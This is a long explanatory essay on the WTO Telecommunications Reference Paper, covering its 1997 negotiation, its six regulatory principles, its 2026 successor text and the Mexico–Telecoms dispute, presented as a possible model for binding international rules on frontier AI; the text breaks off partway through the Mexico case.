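# The WTO Telecommunications Reference Paper as a Precedent for Binding Rules on Frontier AI

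## What was agreed on telecommunications in 1997, and how can a trade agreement bind a regulator?

The Reference Paper is a short text of regulatory principles for telecommunications, dated 24 April 1996. In February 1997, 69 governments concluded an agreement on basic telecommunications at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and most took on the Reference Paper as a treaty obligation at the same time. Basic telecommunications means carrying a customer's voice or data from one point to another without altering it. It includes telephone calls, leased lines, mobile service and satellite links. The WTO administers the treaties that govern most of world trade and a procedure for settling governments' disputes about them.

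Trade treaties mostly forbid governments from doing things, such as capping imports or taxing foreign goods more heavily than local ones. Governments that took on the Reference Paper instead agreed to regulate telecommunications along stated lines and to answer to their trading partners if they failed. That makes the paper a possible precedent for binding rules on frontier AI. There appears to be no official proposal for an AI version, so anyone weighing the idea has to treat it as a design and begin with what made the telecommunications version binding and why governments tolerated it.

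### Why an open telephone market could stay closed

Sherman notes in *"Wildly Enthusiastic" About the First Multilateral Agreement on Trade in Telecommunications Services* that the starting point was the national monopoly. In many countries the state owned the telephone company and wrote its rules, sometimes with the same people doing both jobs.

Suppose such a country promises to let foreign telephone companies in. An entrant gets its licence, installs a switch and signs up a few thousand customers in the capital. Those customers want to call everyone else, all of whom are on the incumbent's network. The incumbent can refuse to link the two networks, demand a ruinous price for the link, or agree and then take two years to provide it. The entrant can complain only to a ministry that owns the incumbent and collects its profits. The government has done exactly what it promised, but the market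 is about as closed as before.

The Coalition of Service Industries (1997), a lobby for American banks, insurers, carriers and other service companies, argued that promises of market entry had little value unless entrants could also use the incumbent's network on non-discriminatory terms and at cost-oriented rates. No newcomer could afford to build a second network reaching every home. The lobby represented large business customers and had an obvious interest in cheaper lines. But Noam and Drake, who presented the cases for and against the deal in *The 1997 WTO Agreement on Telecommunications*, similarly argued that the right to enter might mean little without a right to interconnect (to link one network to another so that users of each can reach the other).

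So the negotiators needed promises about market entry and about how the regulator would behave afterwards. The treaty they were working under was well equipped to handle entry, but for regulators' conduct it only gave governments a place to add commitments, without specifying what those should contain.

### How the services treaty works

That treaty is the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), in force since 1995. It came out of the Uruguay Round, the 1986–1994 trade negotiation that also created the WTO. It consists of a common set of articles, annexes on particular sectors and topics, and schedules in which each member lists the service sectors it opens and the conditions it keeps.

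Services cross borders in more ways than goods do, and the GATS covers four of them, called modes:

- Mode 1, cross-border supply: the service itself travels, as when a call from one country ends in another.
- Mode 2, consumption abroad: the customer travels and buys the service there.
- Mode 3, commercial presence: the supplier sets up locally, by building a network or buying into an existing company.
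- Mode 4, presence of natural persons: the supplier's staff come to work in the country for a time.

Mode 3 mattered most to telephone companies. The WTO's *Telecommunication Services* (2009) estimates that even a decade after the deal, cross-border services brought in only about 5 to 10 per cent of telecommunications revenue.

The duty of most-favoured-nation treatment applies almost everywhere, whatever a member has put in its schedule. It requires a member to treat the services and suppliers of every other member at least as well as it treats those of any other country. A government selling its telephone company therefore cannot write the tender to suit investors from one friendly state, even if it has never promised to open its telephone market. Members could avoid this duty only by filing an exemption for a particular measure.

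Each WTO member chooses whether to open its markets, sector by sector and mode by mode. *The GATS and new rules for regulators* (Tuthill 1997), by a senior member of the WTO's staff, is a guide for telephone regulators who had just learned that trade law applied to them. It remains a clear account of what the entries in a member's schedule mean.

A market access commitment under Article XVI is a promise not to impose six kinds of limits: on the number of suppliers, the value of transactions or assets, the quantity of output, the number of employees, the legal form a supplier may take, and foreign ownership. This list is exhaustive. A member can keep any of these limits by writing it into its schedule.

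A national treatment commitment under Article XVII is a promise to treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than like domestic ones. A law that sets the same rules for everyone can still break this promise if, in practice, it makes competing harder for foreign suppliers.

Neither the market access nor the national treatment commitment in the GATS deals directly with a new entrant stalled by the regulator or the incumbent. Article XVI, on market access, does not list licensing procedures or a regulator's failure to make the incumbent connect its rivals. If the incumbent treats all newcomers equally badly, local or foreign, there may be no breach of national treatment either. The GATS Annex on Telecommunications obliged members to give suppliers of scheduled services, such as foreign banks, access to public networks on reasonable terms, but it did not single out the dominant carrier or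 require it to connect competitors at cost-related rates.

Article XVIII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) allows a member to add commitments to its schedule on regulatory matters that the articles on market access and national treatment do not cover, such as qualifications, standards or licensing. According to Tuthill, nobody had used Article XVIII before the telecommunications talks.

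### From a schedule entry to a trade dispute

Tuthill illustrated all this with an imaginary country that has two telephone operators and plans full competition from 2001. Its schedule entry for voice telephone service would look roughly like this:

| Mode of supply | Limits on market access | Limits on national treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border supply | Until December 2000, only over the two operators' networks; then none | None |
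| Consumption abroad | None | None |
| Commercial presence | Until December 2000, two operators only, foreign equity up to 49%; then none | Until December 2000, most board members must be nationals; then none |
| Presence of natural persons | None | None |
| Additional commitments | Reference Paper attached | |

"None" means the government keeps no limits. Before 2001 this country may limit foreign investors to 49 per cent, but it may not return to a single operator or lower the limit to 30 per cent. The government can always be more liberal than its schedule, but to be less liberal it must renegotiate and compensate its trading partners.

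Suppose a foreign company applies for a licence in 2002 and the regulator refuses on the grounds that two operators are enough. The refusal limits the number of suppliers, which the schedule rules out. The company cannot bring a WTO case itself, but its home government can. Noam and Drake describe the steps as they stood in 1997. The two governments first consult. If that fails, a panel hears the case, normally within six months. The WTO's Dispute Settlement Body then has sixty days to act on the panel's report unless one side appeals, which may add up to ninety days. A government that loses is supposed to change the measure. If it doesn't, the two sides can negotiate compensation, and as a last resort the WTO can authorise the winner to retaliate against the loser's trade.

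In a second case, the regulator grants the licence but then does nothing while the incumbent refuses to connect the newcomer. There is no quota or discriminatory law, but the last line of the table attaches the Reference Paper. One of its six principles is that a major supplier, roughly a carrier with enough control over the market to set the terms for everybody else, must interconnect with rivals. The government has promised to ensure that this happens, so its regulator's inaction breaches the treaty, and the same sequence of consultation, panel and possible retaliation follows.

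The GATS applies to measures by members, including laws, regulations, administrative decisions and actions at every level of government, and places no duties on telephone companies. The WTO's *International Mobile Roaming* (2011) explains that some GATS provisions nevertheless make a member responsible for ensuring that suppliers behave in a certain way. The Reference Paper contains provisions of this kind. A member is therefore responsible for its regulator's actions and, through the regulator, for the conduct of a company it may no longer own. The WTO cannot overrule the regulator directly, so pressure comes from the member's own trade ministry, which wants to avoid sanctions on unrelated exports.

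Noam and Drake doubted that the arrangement would work smoothly, because a trade panel might be poorly suited to something as intricate as interconnection. A later case against Mexico tested that doubt.

### The negotiations, 1994 to 1998

The Uruguay Round itself had done little for the telephone. At its end, 55 governments made promises on value-added services, such as e-mail or online databases, where monopolies mattered less. Only twenty-two made any promise on basic services, by Noam and Drake's count, and those tended to be narrow. The count in the ITU's *Second Draft of the Secretary-General's Report* (1997) is just eight, presumably on a stricter view of what deserved counting. (The ITU, the International Telecommunication Union, is the United Nations agency for the sector. It had been the home of international telephone diplomacy for over a century.)

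Ministers meeting in Marrakesh in April 1994 therefore agreed to continue negotiating. Their *Decision on Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications* set up a negotiating group that any government could join. The first to join included the United States, Japan and Mexico. Thirty-three governments were soon taking part, and another twenty-four were observers. The participants set a deadline of April 1996 and agreed not to adopt measures in the meantime that would improve their bargaining positions.

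The group spent much of its time on conceptual questions. One was whether a cap on the number of mobile operators was a trade barrier if it existed only because radio spectrum is scarce. Another was how a schedule should deal with a duty to serve remote villages, which might unintentionally keep foreign operators out. Noam and Drake judge that the breakthrough was the agreement to use a common text on regulation, drafted by the Americans, which governments could attach to their schedules as an additional commitment.

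The Reference Paper, the WTO's *Telecommunications Services* (1996), is dated 24 April 1996. The talks missed their deadline that month, by which time forty-eight governments had made offers. According to *The WTO Negotiations on Basic Telecommunications*, forty-four of the offers included some commitment on regulation, but only thirty-one used the Reference Paper. The United States thought several important countries had offered too little, and some American companies disliked parts of the deal.

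Most-favoured-nation treatment helps to explain the American refusal. The United States would have had to extend any concession to every WTO member, including those that had conceded nothing. A country with a large market gives up its best leverage by opening that market on those terms, so it has good reason to wait until enough other countries have made concessions.

A successor group met nine times between July 1996 and February 1997. More governments joined and offers improved. President Clinton and other leaders intervened in the last days to quiet objections, and the negotiators finished on 15 February 1997. The result was 55 schedules covering 69 governments, because the European Communities submitted one schedule for all their member states. World telecommunications revenue was about $602 billion in 1995, and the WTO (1997) put the 69 governments' share at just over 91 per cent. The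 ITU's figure was 94 per cent. Five participants (the European Communities, the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia) accounted for 77 per cent of the world market, so most of this coverage depended on agreement among them. CAREC's *Sectoral Review Telecommunications Services* counts more than forty developing countries that also took part.

The legal instrument of the 1997 agreement is the Fourth Protocol to the GATS, though people often speak of the agreement as a treaty in its own right. The protocol fills less than a page and contains no telecommunications rules of its own. Its operative sentence provides that the attached schedules supplement or modify members' existing schedules, so all the substance is in the attachments. Nine governments also attached exemptions from most-favoured-nation treatment. The American exemption covered one-way satellite transmission.

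The Protocol was due to take effect on 1 January 1998 if every participant had accepted it by then. Some had not, so the text let those that had decide among themselves when it would begin. They met on 26 January, and the United States, which had been stalling, said it wanted to start as soon as possible. Japan proposed 5 February, as TWN's *Telecom Pact to Enter into Force 5 February* (1998) reported, and the agreement entered into force that day. The remaining participants had until 31 July to accept it.

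### Why governments accepted limits on their regulators

Governments had closely guarded their sovereign right to regulate telephones for as long as telephones had existed, so the willingness of so many to bind themselves needs explaining.

Ordinary trade bargaining partly explains why governments agreed to open their markets. Carriers that wanted to sell abroad came to believe that they would gain access to foreign markets only if their home markets opened too, and they pressed their governments to agree. Their customers also wanted open markets. The ITU calculated that consumers were paying at least three times as much per minute for international calls as for domestic ones, although the costs might be much the same. The WTO's Director-General, Renato Ruggiero, said that companies as a group spent more on telecommunications than on oil. The Coalition of Service Industries formed a special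 working group in July 1996, as the talks resumed, to give business users a voice in them. Holding the talks in a trade forum also mattered, because it brought trade and finance ministries into decisions that telecommunications ministries were used to making alone.

Many governments had also already decided on reform, so accepting the Reference Paper required little further change from them. Several European Union states were committed to opening public telephony to competition by January 1998, regardless of the outcome in Geneva. Fifty-nine of the 69 governments promised to allow at least two competing network operators in some part of the voice market, and competing networks need interconnection rules with or without a treaty. Tuthill thought the Reference Paper's obligations broadly matched what specialists already considered good practice.

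A binding commitment could also be useful to the governments that made it. Twenty-five governments promised competition from a specified future date, often for reforms they had planned but not yet carried out. Tuthill reports that many were developing countries that wanted a GATS commitment to keep their own plans on track. A finance minister who expects the state telephone company to fight a reform, or the next cabinet to drop it, benefits from making it an obligation to other countries. Foreign investors benefit too, since they can put money into a network with less fear that the rules will change. The ITU warned that countries staying outside the agreement might find it hard to attract foreign capital.

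Still, the bargaining seems to have led governments to promise more than they were going to do anyway. According to Noam and Drake, the promises of 1994 mostly froze existing policy, while many of those made in 1997 went further than the reforms governments had already adopted at home. How much the bargaining added is hard to say, partly because the accounts come largely from people close to the deal. Tuthill worked for the WTO, and the Coalition had lobbied for the outcome it praised.

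### A text that governments could take in part

The Reference Paper binds a government only if that government writes it into its schedule of commitments. Each government could include the whole text, change it, take parts of it or leave it out. By Tuthill's count, 57 of the 69 participants adopted it in full or with fairly minor changes, six took selected parts or wrote their own wording, and six made no commitment on regulation.

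Other counts from the time vary slightly. The ITU's first draft report listed 61 governments as accepting the text in whole or in part, and its second draft listed 63, which agrees with Tuthill. The Coalition counted 65. These differences matter less than the "minor modifications". The standard text is only a template, so a particular country's obligations have to be read from its own schedule.

By May 2009, the number of governments with telecommunications commitments of some kind had grown to 108. According to the WTO, 82 of them had adopted the Reference Paper with few or no changes, and about seven more had adopted parts of it or their own version.

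Every government that joined the WTO between the 1997 deal and 2009 accepted the Reference Paper's rules. This suggests that applicants were less free to refuse them than founding members were. Applicants had to satisfy the existing members before they could join, while a founding member could decline the rules and lose nothing it already had.

### Terms for an AI version

Tuthill suggested in 1997 that the technique, a common text from which governments could choose what to adopt, might serve as a model for other sectors. In 2009 telecommunications was still the only service sector in which WTO members had negotiated additional commitments.

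Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Compute means the chips and data centres, owned or rented, that developers use to train and run these models. Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to the incumbent's network, although how close is debatable.

Model access means the ability of customers and other companies to use a model, either through an interface that the developer controls or by holding the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and running it themselves. Regulatory inspection means the examination of a model by officials to check for dangers. A country could require inspection of every frontier model and still leave competitors without model access.

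A safety restriction is a public rule that limits the development, release, sale or export of AI in order to prevent serious harm. An example would be a ban on publishing the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A developer's own decision to withhold a model would not count, because no public authority made it. A licensing rule would not count either if its real purpose was to protect a domestic AI company from foreign competition.

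## What does the Reference Paper require of governments?

The Reference Paper defines three terms and sets out six principles in about three pages. Most of its sentences are written without specifying who must act (for example, interconnection "will be ensured" and appropriate measures "shall be maintained"), but the duties fall on each government that has attached the text to its schedule. Governments legally owe these duties to the other WTO members, though in practice the beneficiaries are mostly carriers trying to compete with an incumbent.

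### Who counts as a major supplier

The Reference Paper defines "users" as both consumers and companies that buy network services to sell their own. An essential facility is a part of a public network that only one or a few suppliers provide and that competitors cannot feasibly replace, for economic or technical reasons. In 1996, the obvious example was the wires running into people's homes. A major supplier is one that can materially affect the price or supply terms on which others take part in the market, either because it controls essential facilities or because of how it uses its market position. A mobile operator with most of a country's subscribers could therefore be a major supplier even if its rivals can build their own masts.

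The WTO text gives no market share above which a carrier becomes a major supplier. *A Framework for Implementing the GATS Reference Paper*, a clause-by-clause guide from the United States Telephone Association, argued that market share alone could not settle the question and that regulators should also consider factors such as how readily customers could switch and how easily competitors could enter. The association's members were local telephone companies that would bear a major supplier's duties at home, so they had reason to want a test that was hard to meet.

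In one respect, though, the definition is easier to meet than the American antitrust doctrine of essential facilities. According to the guide, the plaintiff in MCI v. AT&T had to prove, among other things, that the monopolist had denied a competitor the use of the facility. Under the Reference Paper, a major supplier's duties depend on what it is able to do, so they can apply to a carrier that has never refused a competitor access.

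### Competitive safeguards

A government must maintain "appropriate measures" to prevent major suppliers, acting alone or together, from engaging in anti-competitive practices. The text names three practices, without limiting the duty to them:

- Anti-competitive cross-subsidy. The incumbent overcharges for local calls, where it has no rival, and uses the money to sell international calls below cost until its competitors give up.
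- Misuse of competitors' information. An entrant asking for a link has to reveal where it plans to build and how much traffic it expects, which the incumbent's sales department would love to know.
- Withholding technical or commercial information. The incumbent changes its equipment without warning, and the entrant's calls stop going through.

This is a loose duty. The text does not define "anti-competitive", and a government could meet the requirement through competition law, licence conditions or separate accounts for the incumbent's different businesses. Even the named practices are open to argument. USTA thought a carrier should be free to cut prices where it faced competition and raise them where it faced less, since this might only bring prices closer to costs. An entrant competing with that carrier might well call this a cross-subsidy. A government with no measures at all would clearly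 be in breach, but it is hard to say how weak enforcement would have to be to count as a breach.

### A new carrier asks for a link

The interconnection principle is much longer and more precise. Tuthill reports that negotiators thought the GATS Annex on Telecommunications was too vague to stop an incumbent from obstructing its rivals. For example, the Annex had no clear rules on how quickly a carrier had to provide access or whether it could make customers buy things they did not need.

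Suppose a country has opened its local telephone market and attached the whole Reference Paper to its schedule. A new carrier builds a network in the capital and asks the incumbent for a link. The incumbent offers one in eighteen months, at a single exchange 200 kilometres away, for ten cents a minute, but only if the new carrier also rents the incumbent's billing system.

The location is the easiest part to challenge. The government must ensure interconnection with a major supplier at any technically feasible point in the network, so if the newcomer can physically connect at an exchange in the capital, the incumbent can't send it to the provinces. The newcomer may also ask to connect at a point that the incumbent doesn't offer to most users, but it must then pay charges reflecting the cost of building the extra facilities. USTA wanted regulators to consider efficiency when judging feasibility,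 because a rival could otherwise raise the incumbent's costs by demanding awkward connections. The clause on location mentions only technical feasibility, although the clause on terms and rates refers to economic feasibility.

The link must also be at least as good as the one the incumbent provides for its own like services, its subsidiaries or other companies. For example, if calls from the incumbent's mobile subsidiary go through at six in the evening, the newcomer's calls should too.

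The rate the incumbent charges a newcomer must be "cost-oriented", transparent and reasonable, but the Reference Paper gives no formula for calculating it. Suppose the incumbent sells a call for ten cents a minute. Carrying the call over the final stretch, which is all the newcomer needs, costs the incumbent two cents. Its other costs are three cents and its profit is five. If the incumbent demands the full ten cents from the newcomer, what should the newcomer pay instead?

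A cost-oriented rate could be two cents, the long-run incremental cost, meaning the extra cost over time of carrying the additional traffic. Nordås (2020) compares the Reference Paper with European rules and the EU–Canada trade agreement (CETA) in *The WTO Reference Paper meets EU common regulatory policy in CETA*, and reports that price regulation typically sets the cap at this cost. USTA suggested the Efficient Component Pricing Rule, which adds the profit the incumbent forgoes when a customer leaves, bringing the rate to seven cents. The newcomer could then undercut the incumbent only by keeping its own remaining costs below three cents, so the rule admits efficient competitors but preserves the incumbent's five-cent profit. Both rates are based on costs, and the difference between them could decide whether the newcomer survives. In the case against Mexico, a WTO panel later had to decide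 what "cost-oriented" meant.

The billing system is easier to judge, because the incumbent must unbundle its offer enough that the newcomer does not pay for network components or facilities it doesn't need. The text requires only that interconnection be timely, so it is less clear whether an eighteen-month wait is acceptable. USTA, to its credit, acknowledged that incumbents could use delay to hold back competition and recommended a strict timetable.

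The government must make the procedures for negotiating interconnection public. It must also ensure that the major supplier publishes either its interconnection agreements or a reference offer, which is a standard set of terms open to anyone. These rules let the newcomer find out whether others got a better deal.

If the two companies still disagree, the newcomer can go to an independent domestic body, which may be the telecommunications regulator. The body must resolve disputes over terms, conditions and rates within a reasonable time. Governments may let carriers go to it at any point or make them negotiate for a published period first, a compromise between existing national practices. The GATS already required governments to give suppliers a way to challenge official decisions, and the Reference Paper added a way to settle disputes between two carriers, one of which may be entirely private.

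All these duties concern links with major suppliers, so the newcomer has no duty to connect anyone else. The interconnection principle also applies only where a government has made specific commitments, so a country that has kept local telephony out of its schedule does not have to guarantee a foreign carrier a local link.

### Universal service

Universal service means making telephones available to people whom no company would serve for profit. Each member has the right to choose the kind of universal service it wants, but must pursue it in a way that is transparent, non-discriminatory, competitively neutral and no more burdensome than that kind of service requires.

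Suppose a government wants a working telephone within five kilometres of every village. Its trading partners can challenge how it pursues that goal, but they cannot object that ten kilometres would be enough. A levy on all carriers in proportion to their revenue would probably be acceptable. A levy on newcomers alone, paid directly to the incumbent, would not be competitively neutral. Making every carrier run its own line to every village would be more burdensome than the goal requires if one line were enough.

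This is a necessity test that measures the burden against an aim the government sets for itself. Tuthill notes that it builds on Article VI of the GATS, which contains similar rules for licensing and technical standards. USTA wanted stricter rules that would phase out hidden subsidies and limit support to the gap between the price of a service and what poorer users could afford. The Reference Paper leaves those choices to governments.

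### Licences

Where a carrier needs a licence, the government must publish all the criteria, the time a decision normally takes and the terms of individual licences. It must also tell rejected applicants why they were rejected, if they ask. The GATS already required regulators to tell applicants the outcome within a reasonable time, in sectors where the government had made commitments. Tuthill reports that some Uruguay Round negotiators had wanted to go further on licensing but could not get a consensus, and that the telecommunications negotiators did go further for their own sector.

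A trading partner can easily check whether a government has met these duties by looking for the criteria on the regulator's website. But the duties require little beyond openness. This principle does not limit which criteria a government can use, though other commitments may.

### What "independent" means

The Reference Paper requires the regulatory body to be "separate from, and not accountable to, any supplier of ...". The regulator's decisions and procedures must be impartial toward all market participants.

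The required independence is therefore independence from telephone companies. *Regulatory independence* (2020) explains why this came first. Where the telephone company was part of the ministry, the officials who might regulate it often had close personal and professional ties to the people who ran it, so even an honest official would look compromised to a foreign investor.

The Reference Paper does not require regulators to be independent of ministers. The ITU's *Final Report on Question 8/1* (2001), on how to set up an independent regulator, concluded that a ministry could qualify as one as long as it had no direct commercial relationship with an operator. Japan and Korea had adopted the Reference Paper and still regulated through their ministries. USTA thought it mattered little whether a regulator sat under a ministry, as in India, or was separate from it, as in Britain, provided that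 it had clear powers and stable responsibilities.

This leaves considerable room for political interference. If a minister tells the regulator to delay a newcomer's licence application until after an election, the order does not by itself breach the requirement of separation, because the minister is not a telephone company. If the aim is to protect the incumbent, the order does breach the requirement of impartiality, but a foreign government would have to show that the regulator had favoured one side, and the order alone would not be enough.

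National laws often go much further than the Reference Paper in protecting a regulator's independence. *Regulatory independence* uses the American Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 to regulate railways, as its model. The commission had five members with staggered terms, no more than three of them from one party. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The article calls protection from removal perhaps the most important safeguard. Germany's regulator sits inside the economics ministry, but the ministry does not approve or review its decisions. The Reference Paper requires none of these protections. Nordås reads it as requiring adequate resources for the regulator, but its two sentences on the regulator don't mention money or staff.

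The two standards differ considerably. In a database from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) cited by Nordås, a regulator counts as independent only if, among other things, the ministry cannot instruct or overrule it in its daily work. Fifteen of the 45 countries did not meet this definition. They included Canada, Belgium and Ireland, even though Canada and the European Union had both adopted the Reference Paper.

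### Frequencies, numbers and rights of way

The sixth principle covers scarce resources, such as radio frequencies, telephone numbers and permission to dig for laying cable. Governments must allocate these through objective, timely, transparent and non-discriminatory procedures, but they can choose which procedures to use, such as an auction or a contest judged on the quality of the bids.

Governments must also publish the current state of allocated frequency bands, but they need not identify in detail the frequencies set aside for specific government uses. Negotiators agreed to this exception because of concerns about military and security secrets.

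Tuthill describes a February 1997 note in which the chairman of the negotiating group addressed whether limits based on spectrum were trade barriers. The chairman concluded that managing spectrum was not in itself a limit on market access, even though it could affect how many suppliers were technically feasible. A regulator could presumably license only three mobile networks if the frequencies had room for only three, but stopping at three when there was room for five would look much more like an ordinary quota.

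### A duty to regulate

The Reference Paper requires governments to regulate the incumbent telephone company, which promises on market access and national treatment do not. A government that ended its telephone monopoly, repealed its telecommunications law and closed its regulator would keep those promises if it imposed no quotas and favoured no local company. It would still break the Reference Paper, because nobody would be left to make the incumbent connect its rivals, publish its terms or charge a cost-oriented rate.

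Sherman writes that countries had never before agreed to abide by competition rules in a multilateral setting. Some parts of the Reference Paper limit what governments may do, as most trade commitments do, notably the conditions on universal service and on allocating frequencies. But the safeguards and the interconnection rules require governments to have laws in place and officials who make decisions under them. Governments may choose how to arrange this. New Zealand, for example, had no dedicated telecommunications regulator and relied on its general competition authority and courts, according to the ITU.

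Nordås objects that the Reference Paper could oblige governments to over-regulate, because it has no provision for forbearance, meaning a regulator's choice not to regulate once competition is working. The European Union keeps a list of telecommunications markets where a company may be powerful enough to need special rules in advance. The list had 18 markets in 2003, seven in 2007, and later four.

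The objection is weaker than it first seems, because the interconnection duty applies only to major suppliers and lapses if competition leaves a market without one. The objection still applies where a carrier remains powerful but the regulator believes that ordinary competition law can keep it in check. European regulators may then withdraw special rules, but a government that has accepted the Reference Paper in full would probably still have to ensure cost-oriented interconnection. Later treaties have given governments more discretion. CETA permits forbearance, and a trade agreement published by the UK government allows its parties to rely on market forces, particularly where competition is likely or entry is easy.

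### The 2026 version

Thirty years later, a group of WTO members put the same six principles, almost word for word, into the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which appears in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The agreement needs 45 acceptances to take effect. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States and Brazil have joined India and Pakistan in questioning its legal status.

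An annex to the new agreement contains the 1996 principles, and Article 21 requires every party to follow them. Governments could adopt the original Reference Paper in part or rewrite it, but parties to the new agreement may not make reservations without the consent of the others.

Article 21 also adds that the regulator may not hold a financial interest in a supplier of public telecommunications networks and services, or help operate or manage one. Other parts of the government may still own shares, so a finance ministry can keep its stake in the national carrier while a separate agency regulates it. This settles a point that the 1996 wording left unclear, since a ministry that owned a telephone company could argue that it was separate from the company and not accountable to it. The *TiSA Annex on Telecommunication Services*, a leaked draft from talks on an earlier services agreement, contains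 nearly the same ban in brackets, with Korea proposing "equity" in place of "financial interest". In 2026 the parties still did not require the regulator to be independent of ministers.

The regulator must have the power to carry out its legal functions, including the power to impose sanctions, and must use that power transparently and in good time. The 1996 text required a regulator but did not specify that it should be able to impose sanctions.

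Article 21 also covers unbundled access to essential facilities. Interconnection joins two networks, while unbundled access lets a competitor use part of the incumbent's network, such as the wire into a customer's home, in its own service. Under the 1996 text, a newcomer seeking interconnection did not have to pay for components it did not need. The new agreement requires governments to empower their regulators to decide which essential facilities a major supplier must make available, and to order access to them separately. The terms must be reasonable, non-discriminatory and transparent, but the article does not require cost-oriented prices. A regulator does not have to use this power in any particular case. If it declines to act on a dispute about such access, it must give written reasons if a supplier involved asks, and the supplier may still go to court.

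Two footnotes narrow these obligations. Footnote 17 excludes broadcasting from the annex and lets regulators temporarily exempt rural local carriers from certain interconnection duties. It also limits the main interconnection duty to major suppliers that control essential facilities. A mobile operator with most of a country's subscribers might therefore escape that duty if its rivals can build their own masts. These limits apply only to the extent that they are consistent with a party's existing GATS schedule, so a government that accepted the 1996 text in full cannot use the footnote to avoid its earlier commitments.

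Under footnote 18, nothing in the article or the annex requires a party to make new commitments on market access or national treatment. A government could therefore accept the whole agreement and keep its telephone monopoly if its schedule already allowed it. The country would then have an impartial regulator with the power to impose sanctions, even though the incumbent would have no competitors to connect to its network.

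## What happened when the rules were enforced against Mexico?

Only one dispute about the Reference Paper has reached a WTO ruling. In August 2000 the United States complained that Mexico was letting its dominant telephone company, Teléfonos de México (Telmex), overcharge American carriers for completing calls to Mexican numbers. The case, Mexico – Telecoms, produced the first WTO ruling to deal only with services. The United States won most of the case, based on a reading of the Reference Paper that Mexico never accepted.

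### One price for every call into Mexico

Telmex had a monopoly on long-distance and international calls until 1997, when Mexico let in competitors. By the time of the case, as Sidak and Singer report in *Uberregulation without Economics* (2004), there were 27 long-distance carriers. Eleven of them ran international gateways, the exchanges where foreign calls enter the country. American companies could own up to 49 per cent of a Mexican carrier but could not control one. So when someone in Chicago called Guadalajara, an American carrier took the call to the border, handed it to a Mexican carrier and paid a settlement rate, a per-minute fee to complete, or "terminate", the call.

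Mexico's International Long Distance Rules of December 1996 stopped the operators of the eleven gateways from competing for this business by cutting the fee. The Mexican carrier with the largest share of outgoing calls to a country negotiated the settlement rate with that country's carriers, and all the others had to charge the same rate. Telmex had 62 per cent of outgoing international traffic and its closest competitor had at most 20 per cent, so Telmex set the rate. The rules also required Mexican carriers to divide incoming calls in proportion to their outgoing ones, a system called proportional return.

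Suppose Alestra, a competitor of Telmex with about 14 per cent of outgoing traffic, persuades an American carrier to send it 30 million of the 100 million minutes of calls coming from the United States in a month. Alestra may keep 14 million. It must pass the other 16 million to its competitors, with the fee for them minus a switching charge, or pay those competitors compensation. It can't offer a lower price, and it gains almost nothing by winning more American business. Neven and Mavroidis explain in *Mexico*, a commentary on the ruling, that a company in Telmex's position will charge roughly what a monopolist would, because it knows that nobody may undercut it. A Mexican carrier could still profit from selling more outgoing calls, since these entitled it to more of the lucrative incoming ones.

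Some carriers tried to get around Mexico's rules. According to the US Trade Representative's *First Written Submission of the United States of America* (2002), AT&T and Alestra agreed on a rate far below Telmex's, but the Mexican regulator, Cofetel, rejected the deal in July 1999. In May 2002, Cofetel also rejected a request from Laredo and Nuevo Laredo, which face each other across the border, for cheaper calls between the two towns. Mexico had told the OECD that the rules "might not be the optimum for competition".

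American carriers sent 5.5 billion minutes of calls to Mexico in 2000, the largest one-way flow in the world, and Mexican carriers charged them more than $1 billion for those calls. Commercial rivalry probably mattered too. Neven and Mavroidis relay one account in which Sprint had secured Telmex as its Mexican partner in the mid-1990s, while AT&T and MCI had to settle for smaller partners and asked the American government for help.

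### From complaint to ruling

The United States and Mexico held consultations in October 2000 and January 2001. USTR's *U.S. Wins Telecommunications Case against Mexico in WTO* (2004) credits these talks with lower interconnection rates inside Mexico and new measures to regulate Telmex as a dominant carrier. But Mexico kept its rules on international calls, and in February 2002 the United States asked for a WTO panel to rule on them.

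The panel began work in August 2002 and published its report on 2 April 2004, well past the usual six months. According to USTR's *Measures Affecting Telecommunications Services*, its chairman blamed the delay on the complexity of the issues and the need to translate everything between Spanish and English. An entrant seeking a fair price would have waited three years and seven months from the original complaint for the report, and longer for Mexico to comply.

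### Why a call from Chicago counted as a service supplied into Mexico

The interconnection duties apply only where a government has made specific commitments, so the panel had to establish what Mexico had promised. Mexico's schedule opened cross-border telephone service to foreign carriers on condition that calls pass through a carrier with a Mexican concession. Mexico argued that this commitment didn't cover the American carriers, because a cross-border supplier must itself carry the customer's call inside Mexico, and they carried calls only as far as the border.

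The panel disagreed. Telephone companies normally depend on another operator to complete a call, and the panel reasoned that a company is "no less a supplier solely because elements of the service are subcontracted". The American carrier sold its customer a complete call from Chicago to Guadalajara, so it was supplying a service from one country into another, regardless of who owned the wires in Mexico.

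Mexico also relied on an informal understanding, reached at the end of the 1997 negotiations, that governments would not bring disputes over accounting rates. These were the prices that national monopolies had for decades agreed for jointly provided international calls and then split between them. *The Mexico — Telecoms Case* (López Linaldi, 2009), a paper on the lessons for South Asian governments, explains that the panel read the understanding narrowly. It protected only countries that charged different rates to different trading partners, which would otherwise have breached most-favoured-nation treatment. The understanding wasn't binding and did not release a government that had adopted the Reference Paper from its duty of cost-oriented interconnection, so a government that wants an exception has to write it into its schedule.

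For the rules to apply, Telmex also had to be a major supplier. The panel defined the relevant market as the termination of calls into Mexico, because an American carrier with a call to Guadalajara has no alternative to having it completed there. Mexican law let Telmex negotiate the price for all Mexican carriers, so it could affect the terms on which other carriers took part in that market.

### How far the rates were from cost

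With no formula for a cost-oriented rate to apply, the United States built its estimate of cost from Telmex's own prices. It listed the parts of the Mexican network that a call from the border uses, then added up what Mexican carriers paid for those same parts. The total was meant as a ceiling, on the assumption that Telmex was not selling to its domestic competitors at a loss. USTR gave these figures, in American cents per minute:

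| Destination in Mexico | Rate charged to American carriers | Estimated maximum cost | Rate as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three largest cities | 5.5 | 2.5 | 220% |
| About 200 other large and medium-sized cities | 8.5 | 3.0 | 283% |
| Everywhere else | 11.75 | 9.28 | 127% |
| Average, weighted by calls | 9.2 | 5.2 | 177% |

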